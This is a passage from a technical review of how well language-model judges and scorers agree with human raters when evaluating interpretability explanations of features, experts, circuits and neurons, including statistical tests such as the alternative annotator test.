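| Same study | Same task | Llama 3.1 8B | The authors | 56 features | r = 0.64 |
| Jin and colleagues | Predicted which passages activate a feature | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 30 features | 97.3% of predictions match; r = 0.74 between scores |
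| Lasy and colleagues | Decided whether a passage fits a description | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 150 pairs | 86% of labels match; kappa 0.60 |
| Liu and colleagues | Rated an account of a feature's function | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 40 features | Spearman 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Khan and colleagues | Rated descriptions of circuit components | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 110 descriptions | kappa 0.75 |

Only the studies by Liu and Khan asked for an opinion of an explanation. In the other rows, the models either acted as scorers or did intruder detection without an explanation.

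### Finding the odd passage out

The 56 features in the intruder-detection study came from SAEs trained on the small language model SmolLM2 135M. Paulo and Belrose picked the right passage 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from a feature's strongest activations. Their scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.84 with those of four models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, QwQ 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% right, compared with 20% for guessing, so its scores contain little information about which features are clearer.

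Those four models agreed with one another more closely than with the human scores, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91. The models may share habits that people don't have, but noise is a simpler explanation, because the human score for each feature came from only 10 to 20 trials and each model's score from 100. If a person's true success rate on a feature is 65%, the observed rate over 15 trials could easily be from 40% to 90%.

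Claude scored lower than people, which reassured Paulo and Belrose. If it had scored higher, it might have been using convoluted patterns that people couldn't see, and a high score would no longer mean that people can understand the feature.

The study also compared the human intruder-detection scores with other automatic scores for the same features, and found correlations of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. Fuzzing and detection both depend on a written description, and a clear feature can have a poor description, so a perfect correlation isn't expected. But detection did little better than a method that uses no description, whose scores correlated at 0.48 with the human ones. That method measures whether passages that activate a feature resemble one another, using an embedding model (which turns text into lists of numbers that can be compared) with only 22 million parameters.

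The detection result matters because SAEBench, C²R and RouterInterp all use versions of that task. Intruder detection and fuzzing are probably better than detection for predicting which features people would find clear, but with only 56 features, the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the detection correlation is about 0.27 to 0.67.

### How a 97% match can go with a correlation of 0.74

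Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators at a university. For each of 30 features, an annotator read passages that activate it, wrote a one-sentence description, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it, for a total of 450 predictions per annotator. GPT-5-mini judged the same new passages using descriptions that a language model had written. The annotators' predictions agreed with GPT-5-mini's 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time.

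The correlations were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, which look much less impressive. Agreement rates and correlations can differ partly because most passages do not activate a given feature. Suppose a person reads 100 passages and marks 4 as active, and a model marks the same 4 and 3 others. They agree on 97 of the 100, but the correlation between their answers is only 0.74.

The correlation that Jin and colleagues report appears to be between scores for whole features, where a score is the share of predictions that were right. Here the problem is that most features get nearly the same score. Take ten features with 15 predictions each:

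| | Features 1–3 | Features 4–5 | Features 6–7 | Features 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's correct predictions, out of 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Model's correct predictions, out of 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 13 |

If the two raters differ on one passage for each of features 4 to 7, they agree on 146 of the 150 predictions, or 97.3%. The correlation between their scores is again 0.74, because a single prediction accounts for much of the difference between a high-scoring feature and a low-scoring one. The match rate is more useful to someone who needs individual predictions, and the correlation to someone who wants to rank features.

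The annotators applied their own descriptions, not the one given to GPT-5-mini, so the check compares two complete procedures in which a person or a model looks at examples, describes the pattern and applies the description. The check is good evidence that people and models find much the same patterns in these features, but neither figure shows whether GPT-5-mini can recognise a bad description. A test of the scorer itself would have given the annotators and GPT-5-mini the same descriptions, including some wrong ones.

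Jin and colleagues then used the scores to compare five types of SAE, and the differences were small. Four of the averages lie between 0.912 and 0.924, so they differ by less than a fifth of one prediction per feature. GPT-5 ranked all five types in the same order as GPT-5-mini, but the human check covered only two of them and was far too small to confirm the order. Jin and colleagues claim only that their training method does not noticeably harm interpretability, which the evidence supports better than it supports a ranking.

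### Matching passages to long descriptions

RouterInterp explains experts, the subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts language model. A router sends each token to a few of the model's many experts. Lasy and colleagues found that a single expert typically handles many unrelated kinds of text, so its description can be a long list. One expert in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and legal citations, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

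Lasy and colleagues checked their scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, by having it and two people each decide whether 150 passages fitted the descriptions of 25 experts. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of the passages (kappa 0.49), and the scorer agreed with people on 86% (kappa 0.60). The difference between the two levels of agreement was not statistically significant, and the estimates are rough, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on each kappa.

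If the raters said "fits" at similar rates, these kappas imply that each said it for about a quarter of the passages. Always answering "doesn't fit" would then have given about 75% agreement.

The low human kappa makes sense because raters had to compare a passage with a list of loosely related patterns, and reasonable readers will disagree about what counts as a match. For the scorer, Lasy and colleagues set the cutoff. Its prompt asked for a score from 0 to 4 and warned against false positives, and they counted scores of 2 or more as a match.

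People and a scorer can agree completely about what a description covers even when the description is wrong. With one set of SAEs, RouterInterp's descriptions of gpt-oss-20b had an average precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, so on average more than half of the passages the scorer accepted had not gone to the expert described. The human check supports the scorer's reading of the descriptions, and the comparison with the router's real choices measures their accuracy.

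### Opinions about what a feature does

A feature can also influence what a model writes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions of this influence by artificially strengthening a feature while the model generated text. GPT-4o mini then received the description and three sets of texts, one generated with that feature strengthened and two with random other features strengthened. It had to pick the set that matched the description, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

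For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini picked correctly 49% of the time using descriptions based on the text that activates a feature, and 55% to 57% of the time using descriptions based on the words that a feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran human evaluations. These are a useful check because GPT-4o mini could miss a subtle effect on the text, which would count against a correct description.

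Liu and colleagues went further and had a model judge the connection between what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. Their agent describes both and explains how they are connected. For example, a feature might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely", so its function is to turn mentions of cats into affectionate language. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated these explanations from 1 (no supported relation) to 5 (strongly supported), with 4 as the passing score.

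Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the plausibility of 40 accounts on a five-point scale, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. The sample was chosen to include accounts with low, middling and high scores.

| | Spearman correlation | Same pass or fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and researcher 1 | 0.81 | 38 of 40 |
| Judge and researcher 2 | 0.78 | 37 of 40 |
| The two researchers | 0.87 | 37 of 40 |

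This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a model judge's rating of a feature explanation can match an expert's. The comparison is fair because each correlation is between two individual raters. But with only 40 accounts, the 95% interval around 0.81 is roughly 0.67 to 0.90, so the judge could be as consistent with the researchers as they are with each other, or noticeably less so.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the accounts and scored them, and the agent could revise an account for up to ten rounds to get it to pass. Over 250 features, the share that passed every test rose from 8% to 80%. Repeated revision could produce accounts that merely appeal to the model, but the researchers rated the final versions and mostly agreed with its scores.

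A second model judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, provided weaker support for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings. The two models gave the same verdict on 80.4% of the accounts from the larger set of 250 features, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed about as often, because at least 200 of those features had already passed. The Spearman correlation between the two models was 0.65, lower than either researcher's correlation with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The difference in samples may explain part of the gap, because the 40 accounts were chosen to vary in quality and most of the 250 had high scores.

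The researchers agreed less about how a feature's input and output were related. They labeled each feature as expressing the same concept in both, expressing different but related concepts, or having no coherent relation, and they chose the same label for 70% of the features (kappa 0.58). Liu and colleagues report, based on a model's labels, that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions do not express the same concept in both. That percentage could change considerably with a different rater, given how often these two specialists disagreed.

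### Descriptions of circuits and plans for testing them

Khan and colleagues studied agents that explain circuits. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so they could write a correct description of every component. At each position, one model outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its first layer detects each "x", and a later attention head averages the results.

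The agents examined a component, proposed what it did, then planned and ran an experiment to test the proposal. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the results, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. Two people rated a sample in the same way, without knowing which model had powered the agent. A description could be rated wrong, partly correct or correct. For instance, an agent said the averaging head above attends mainly to positions with an "x". The head actually attends equally to all earlier positions, so the description was only partly correct.

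| Rated item | Number | Kappa between two people | Kappa between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the whole task | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Description of a component | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Plan for testing a hypothesis | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The last column compares the lower of the two human scores with the lower of the two judges' scores. A smaller sample covering all four agents compares one person with one judge, and its results are less favorable to the judges. For component descriptions, kappa between a person and a judge ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.83 between the two people. For task descriptions, it was 0.73 or 0.74, compared with 0.96 between the two people. On this evidence, the judges are good substitutes for human raters, but they agree with a person less than another person does.

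Everyone found the plans hard to judge, because a person had to decide whether each experiment would support or refute the hypothesis. One agent proposed disabling the averaging head to see whether the running fraction changed. Khan and colleagues count this plan as only partly sound, because it would show that the head matters without showing how it works. The result would be much the same whether the head attended to all positions or mainly to those with an "x". Readers may disagree about such a plan if some focus on the experiment's relevance and others notice a missing control.

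Both the people and the judges rating the descriptions had a correct answer to compare them with. The plans had no such answer key, which probably explains much of the difference in agreement. Ordinary interpretability research has no answer key either, and checking whether a text describes a mechanism inside a network is harder than checking whether two texts describe the same mechanism. The kappa for the plans may therefore be a better guide than the 0.75 to how people and judges would agree on unfamiliar circuits.

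People and the judges ranked the agents in the same order, despite low agreement on individual plans. Both gave GPT-5.4's plans the highest average scores, followed by those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-Coder, though the judges scored a larger set of plans. Averaging can cancel out much of the disagreement about single items, so a judge that is too unreliable to certify one plan could still help to compare agents. Khan and colleagues nevertheless decided against using plan scores as an official measure in their benchmark.

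They also tried three of the agents on a circuit that does addition in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. This circuit had no program to check the descriptions against, so the researchers ran their own experiments to establish what each of ten components did. Three people then rated the agents' descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose descriptions had received the highest scores on the small transformers, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as important because its activity pointed towards the right answer, even when disabling the component had little effect. Such a description could easily convince a judge that had no experimental results to check it against.

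### Crowdworkers and neurons in vision models

The largest human study in this area concerns models that classify images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations, drawn from five explanation methods that were each applied to 100 neurons in each of two vision models. Earlier studies had usually shown people the images that activate a neuron most and asked how well an explanation fitted them. That test can't detect when many other images also fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron.

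Oikarinen and colleagues instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark which images contained the concept named in the explanation. The researchers then correlated these marks with the neuron's activity. The workers did not see the activity or judge the explanation, so they were doing much the same job as a scorer.

Worker errors are a serious problem for this method. In a test with known labels, the workers were wrong about 13% of the time. A typical category covers only 50 of the 50,000 images. If one worker labelled every image with that error rate, they would correctly mark about 44 images as belonging to the category and wrongly mark nearly 6,500 others, and the correlation would almost vanish. Having three workers label each image would also be expensive, at about $600 per explanation.

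The researchers reduced both problems by choosing images that were likely to matter and combining the workers' answers with a formula that allows for errors. They used 90 images per explanation and two workers per image, for a total cost of $720. They chose the images with SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. SigLIP also supplied the automatic scores that they compared with the human results, so this study doesn't test a language model as a judge.

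The human and automatic evaluations ranked the same method first for both vision models. They ranked all five methods in the same order for the vision transformer, but for ResNet-50, the method Describe-and-Dissect came fourth in the automatic evaluation and second in the human one. These comparisons use the human results that excluded SigLIP's estimate of whether each image contained the concept. Results that included it were closer to the automatic ranking, as one would expect, since SigLIP also contributes to the automatic evaluation.

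#### Why lay raters may favour simple descriptions

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' limited knowledge might lead the evaluation to favour simpler descriptions over complex ones that require expertise. The study did not measure this effect, but an example shows how it could arise. Suppose 100 images include 10 skinks, a kind of lizard, and 10 other lizards, and a neuron responds only to the skinks. "Skink" then describes the neuron perfectly, while "lizard" is too broad.

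A worker who knows lizards but can't recognise a skink would label images for "lizard" perfectly, giving a correlation of 0.67 with the neuron. For "skink", the same worker might mark half of the skinks and half of the other lizards, giving a correlation of 0.44. The vaguer description would score higher even though the worker has no preference for it.

Averaging over more workers would not fix this if they all lacked the same knowledge. A language model that can tell the two kinds of lizard apart would correctly disagree with the workers. Low agreement between lay people and a model therefore counts against the model only when the lay people can do the task. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest recruiting experts for specialised descriptions.

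Their main comparison in the human study also kept descriptions short by limiting the winning method to one concept per neuron, although it can describe a neuron by a weighted combination of several. In the automatic evaluation of ResNet-50, allowing it several concepts raised its average correlation from 0.24 to 0.38. It is unknown whether people would have confirmed that improvement, since longer descriptions take more effort to check.

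### Sample sizes, raters and tasks

Most of these checks are too small to show that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. The correlation of 0.74 in the C²R study has a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.87 if the 30 features are treated as a random sample. Estimating a correlation near 0.8 to within 0.05 would take roughly 200 features, more than any of the feature studies in the table used. A larger SAE wouldn't require a larger sample, because a random sample of 200 is almost as informative about 131,000 features as about 16,000.

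The number of ratings can also overstate the sample size, as can repeated answers from one model. RouterInterp's 150 pairs involve 25 experts, and the smaller sample in the circuit study has 68 descriptions of only 17 components. Four agents' descriptions of the same unusually easy component provide little more evidence than a single description.

The choice of raters also affects the results. Paulo and Belrose rated their own features, and Liu and colleagues used specialists. Intruder detection has a correct answer, so wishful thinking can't easily raise the scores, but people who have looked at many features will recognise typical patterns sooner than a newcomer. The results show that a model can agree with a specialist, but leave open whether a doctor or an auditor would find the same features clear when the explanation is meant for them.

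The human baseline is hard to judge when a study has only two human raters, because one careless or unusual rater can change it a lot. Such a study also can't use the alternative annotator test, a formal way to decide whether a model can replace a human rater, because the test needs at least three people.

The type of task matters most when certifying an explanation. In a prediction task, the feature's real activity provides the right answers, and people are needed mainly to show that a human reader could use the description as the scorer does. However, a scorer can sometimes do well without a good description. A judge's opinion has no outside standard unless someone supplies one, as Khan and colleagues did by using networks built from known programs. Evidence that a scorer predicts like a person therefore doesn't validate a judge's ratings of descriptions, even if the scorer and judge are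 the same model.

A check of a model judge also needs explanations that people reject, and the program-failure study had too few of them. Liu and colleagues got them by sampling across the range of scores, and the agents in the circuit study made enough mistakes to produce many bad descriptions.

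## Reanalyses of human ratings: which people the judge agrees with

Suppose three people rate one explanation 3, 3 and 3 out of 5, and another 1, 3 and 5. The median is 3 for both, so a dataset that publishes only medians hides the disagreement about the second. A judge that rates both explanations 3 is scored as fully correct on both, although two of the three people rated the second one differently.

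Merging also hides who gave each rating, so nobody can check whether a judge agrees with experts but not with lay readers, or how well one person matches the rest of the panel. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, audited 13 datasets used to validate model judges. Only SummEval, the set of rated summaries, let Narayanan both compare two groups of people item by item and check whether each group's ratings distinguish between the systems that produced the items. HelpSteer2 releases only the three ratings that agree most, out of up to five per item, which makes its raters look more consistent than they were.

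### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

SummEval has 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, one per article from each of 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. SummEval had already reported in 2021 that the two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated, and it used only the experts' ratings. Narayanan examined how this disagreement between the groups affects a judge's agreement with "humans".

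The judges were six sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of having the model write a rating, Narayanan took the probability it gave to each digit from 1 to 5 and calculated the average. These are the Pearson correlations for the largest model:

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
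|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The same judge can agree fairly well with the experts and hardly at all with the crowdworkers. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the difference. Agreement with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 across model sizes, while average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, with a dip at 3 billion parameters.

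The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so their ratings weren't random, but the ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, and for about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% by chance. Because the crowdworkers tended to give similar ratings to all 16 summaries of an article, their ratings are nearly useless for deciding which system writes better summaries.

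The usual check on human ratings, reliability, would have missed this, because a panel can be consistent about something other than what the researcher wants to measure. Reliability measures how consistent a panel's average rating would be if the exercise were repeated. It was a respectable 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers on coherence.

The experts and crowdworkers followed different procedures, so the difference between the panels does not show that experts are simply better raters. The experts worked in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's first scores. Their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers had one round, saw nobody else's scores, and reached 0.49, which is higher than the experts' first-round agreement. Narayanan claims only that the panels are not interchangeable, and leaves open whether the difference comes from the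 people or the procedure.

The figures of 0.55 and 0.04 come from ratings of summaries, so they can't be used to estimate how far experts and lay people differ about explanations. Raters can check a summary against its article but can't check a feature description from its text alone, which could make the gap between the panels larger or smaller for feature descriptions.

An agreement figure depends on both the judge and the panel of human raters. ACORN's ratings of commonsense explanations came from crowdworkers, so they can't show whether GPT-4o would agree with experts. Liu and colleagues' study can't show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro would agree with lay readers, because the people rating the accounts of features were two SAE researchers.

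The variance check also applies here. Suppose three explainers each describe the same 50 features. If the ratings vary by feature but not by explainer, the raters are probably responding to how clear each feature is, and the ratings can't help anyone choose an explainer.

### Sorting code summaries by how much people agree

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings of short descriptions of what a piece of code does, which are closer to explanations. Three people had rated each of the 1,163 code summaries, for programs in Java and Python, from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo, which had agreed best with people in the original study.

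They sorted the summaries into three groups: those on which all three people gave the same rating, those on which two did, and those on which all three differed. Within each group they calculated the judge's agreement with the median human rating, using Krippendorff's alpha, and compared it with two human baselines. The raw baseline is how well the three people agree with one another, which is unfair to people because only the judge has the advantage of a less noisy target. The matched baseline compares each person with the median of the others. These are the results for content adequacy:

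| Summaries | Share | Judge | People, raw | People, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, all | 100% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Java, all three agree | 51% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Java, two agree | 45% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Java, all differ | 4% | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Python, all | 100% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Python, all three agree | 32% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Python, two agree | 56% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
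| Python, all differ | 12% | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

GPT-4-turbo was clearly worse than people overall. On the Python summaries where two people agreed, it looked better than people on the raw baseline and equal to them on the matched baseline. Matching makes only a small difference here because the median of two remaining raters is still noisy.

The comparison is biased against people on the summaries where all three of them differed, so the judge seems far better there even on the matched baseline. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates it 3. The judge matches the median, while the people who said 2 and 4 are each 1.5 points from the median of the other two people's ratings. Any rater who tends to pick the middle will beat them, even one who knows little about code, because this group includes only summaries on which the three people's ratings were far apart.

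He and colleagues tested this by treating one of the three human raters as the judge and counting a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. This human judge also seemed to beat people, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with GPT-4-turbo's smaller leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. So GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority on contested summaries comes at least largely from how the summaries were selected.

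The choice of baseline made more difference for commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people had rated how well 400 of these messages explained why the change was made. GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.75, above the raw baseline of 0.69 but below the matched baseline of 0.78. On the half of the messages that people disputed most, GPT-4's lead was 0.24 over the raw baseline but a statistically insignificant 0.06 over the matched one. When one group of raters selected the disputed messages and another served as the baseline, the lead was 0.03. A researcher using the raw baseline would have reported that GPT-4 judged these explanations better than people did, which the data don't support.

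Newer judges did not consistently agree more with human raters. For content adequacy, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had agreement scores between 0.49 and 0.59 on Java and between 0.46 and 0.57 on Python, about the same as GPT-4-turbo or lower. For conciseness in Java, GPT-5.5 scored −0.01, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo. One reason may be that the researchers reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and those prompts had been chosen because they worked well with older models. The newer models may also judge conciseness more strictly or just differently.

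He and colleagues propose a single-number measure called Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is 0 for a judge that draws ratings at random, in the proportions people use, and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual people as they are to one another. Items get more weight when people agree on them. An item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0, assuming that people use all five scores equally often. On content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.57 for Java and 0.66 for Python.

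This is a sensible way to rank judges, but it gives almost no information about contested items, which He and colleagues recommend leaving to human reviewers. Identifying those items in new data still requires several human ratings or another sign that people would disagree.

### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures don't settle whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people, who should all rate the same 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

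1. Leave one person out. For each item, calculate how often that person's rating matches the ratings of the others, and do the same for the judge. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.)
2. Calculate the share of items on which the person is at least as close to the others as the judge is, and the share on which the judge is at least as close as the person. Ties count for both.
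3. Subtract the judge's share from the person's. The result, d, is how far the judge is behind.
4. Choose a tolerance, ε, for how far behind the judge may be, given that it is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 if the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 if they are trained, and 0.2 if they are experts.
5. Test whether d is significantly below ε, using t = (d − ε) / (s/√n), where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. If it is, the judge wins against that person.
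6. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, each pass or fail the same 100 explanations. They all agree on 68, and the judge disagrees with them on 18 of those. The other 32 split two to one, with A dissenting on 4, B on 12 and C on 16. The judge agrees with the majority on 3 of A's 4 dissents, 10 of B's 12 and 14 of C's 16.

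| Expert left out | Expert closer to the others | Judge closer to the others | Tied | d | p-value | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 3 | 79 | 0.15 | 0.13 | No |
| B | 18 | 10 | 72 | 0.08 | 0.012 | Yes |
| C | 18 | 14 | 68 | 0.04 | 0.003 | Yes |

For B, d is (18 − 10)/100 = 0.08, s is 0.526, and t is (0.08 − 0.2)/0.0526 = −2.28. After the correction, the second-smallest p-value has to be at most 0.018 for the judge to win twice. It is 0.012, so the judge wins against two of the three experts and passes.

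The judge was behind all three experts (d is positive in every row) and passed only because of the tolerance. With ε at 0.1, it would have lost to all three. It agreed with the majority on 77 explanations, compared with 96 for A, 88 for B and 84 for C, though the experts' counts are slightly helped by each expert being part of the majority.

A tolerance of 0.2 for experts makes sense for labelling a large dataset, because experts are expensive. It makes less sense for certifying an explanation, because the harm from passing a bad one may far outweigh the money saved on experts. Calderon and colleagues accept any tolerance that the researcher can justify, and list the harm from mistakes among the reasons for choosing one.

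### What a pass does not prove

The test also doesn't measure the direction of the errors. Suppose the three experts unanimously failed 20 of the 100 explanations, and the judge's 18 contradictions were all among those 20. The judge would have passed 90% of the explanations that every expert rejected, and the table would be the same.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on SummEval's expert ratings. Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation with the experts, at 0.12, but the highest score on the study's measure of how often a judge does at least as well as a person. The experts had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency. Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s and passed the study's test on that criterion, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version of the test that gives rare ratings more weight, which anyone certifying explanations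 should probably use if most of the explanations are good.

Whether a judge passes also depends on who is on the panel. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could get a judge to pass by choosing weak raters, and they ask researchers to report who the raters are and how well they agree. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail ratings, the highest-scoring judge is one that always gives the majority's verdict, so a judge must repeat the majority's mistakes to get a perfect score.

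*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the test that doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much the panel's alpha falls. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by at most a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04. The paper reports results for 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them about explanations of AI systems. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each case.

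One dataset had small images with known labels, so it could be used to check whether judges that pass the test are accurate. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they were here (94% accuracy on average).

The test is much less informative when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, and agreement among the viewers who rated movie explanations for Wardatzky and colleagues was well below that.

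A judge can also pass overall while disagreeing with a particular group. Omar and colleagues used a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and four models passed when they pooled all the raters. When they required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. For explanations, the groups that matter might be doctors and patients, or interpretability researchers and auditors.

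### Published explanations as the reference

In interpretability research, the human reference is often a published explanation rather than a set of ratings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the parts of a circuit and describes what each one does. They tested it on six circuits that researchers had already explained. GPT-5, as the judge, matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. By this measure the agent did fairly well, though it seldom matched the experts completely.

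Haklay and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to the published explanations. In one circuit, researchers had called attention head 2.6 of the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that at each position it attends mainly to the token just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. In another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, several heads didn't consistently behave as their published label implied. An evaluation that treats the published labels as correct would mark the agent down for reporting such discrepancies.

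Some of the matches were also suspect. One of the six tasks is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit that GPT-2 uses for this is famous among interpretability researchers. Claude could list the circuit's heads and what each does without running any experiments, and GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. An agent and a judge that both already know the answer could agree with the experts, and with each other, without either having examined the network.

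To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the evidence and not only reciting what it remembered. Accuracy fell little below that level, perhaps because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

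#### Swapping parts instead of matching labels

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published explanation. The agent groups the heads in a circuit that it thinks do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's predictions.

A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. For each pair of heads, the researchers replaced one head's weights with the other's, separately for each set, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed over 40 examples. The average of the two changes is the distance between the heads. A head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 when the head clearly belongs in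 its group and negative when it would fit better in another.

Across the five circuits tested, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. So the measure separates careful groupings from random ones, and the experts usually scored higher than the agent. Scores correlated well with how closely groupings matched the experts' for the famous GPT-2 circuit (Kendall's tau of 0.74), but hardly at all for the same task in Pythia-160M (0.03).

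The measure checks only how an agent groups attention heads. An agent that groups them correctly but describes them all wrongly would get the same score as one that describes them well. The measure also leaves out the other components of a circuit. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### Is the judge wrong, or the human reference?

Low agreement can mean that the judge is wrong, that the human raters are wrong, or that the question has no single right answer. The details of the disagreement often show which is more likely.

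When people who could see the relevant evidence agree independently and the judge doesn't, the judge is more likely than they are to be wrong. For example, He et al. used five raters to select the commit messages with high agreement, then compared the sixth rater and GPT-4 with those five. The sixth rater's alpha was 0.93 for describing what had changed and 0.76 for explaining why. GPT-4's was significantly lower on both. The sixth rater had no role in selecting the messages, so selection can't explain the gap. Some of it may come from how GPT-4 used the scale, since alpha is lower when a judge is consistently a point too high or too low.

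Human ratings are a less trustworthy reference when raters lack the evidence or knowledge to answer, or when their ratings don't vary with the thing being compared, as with SummEval's crowdworkers. Agreement among raters doesn't make their ratings reliable in these cases, because people who can't tell a skink from another lizard may all give the same wrong answer.

When human raters disagree with one another, whether a judge matches their median is only weak evidence of how good the judge is. This probably applies to many judgments about features and circuits. Raters in the study by Liu and colleagues often disagreed about how a feature's input and output are related, and raters in the study by Khan and colleagues often disagreed about whether an experiment would test a hypothesis about a circuit.

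An experiment can sometimes settle whether an explanation of what a network does is correct. Measuring where head 2.6 attends required nobody's opinion, and the result was evidence against the published label. But it did not completely settle what to call the head. The head attends most to the previous token in 42% of texts, which is probably far more often than chance would produce, so "previous-token head" describes part of what it does. Whether the label is wrong or only incomplete depends on how often a description has to hold to count as correct, and researchers have to choose that threshold before they can use the label to mark a judge right or wrong.

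## Experiments on length, confidence and plausible wording

The movie study couldn't separate the effect of an explanation's length from the effect of its content. An experiment can do so by making a text longer, more confident or more persuasive without changing whether it is right, then checking whether the ratings change.

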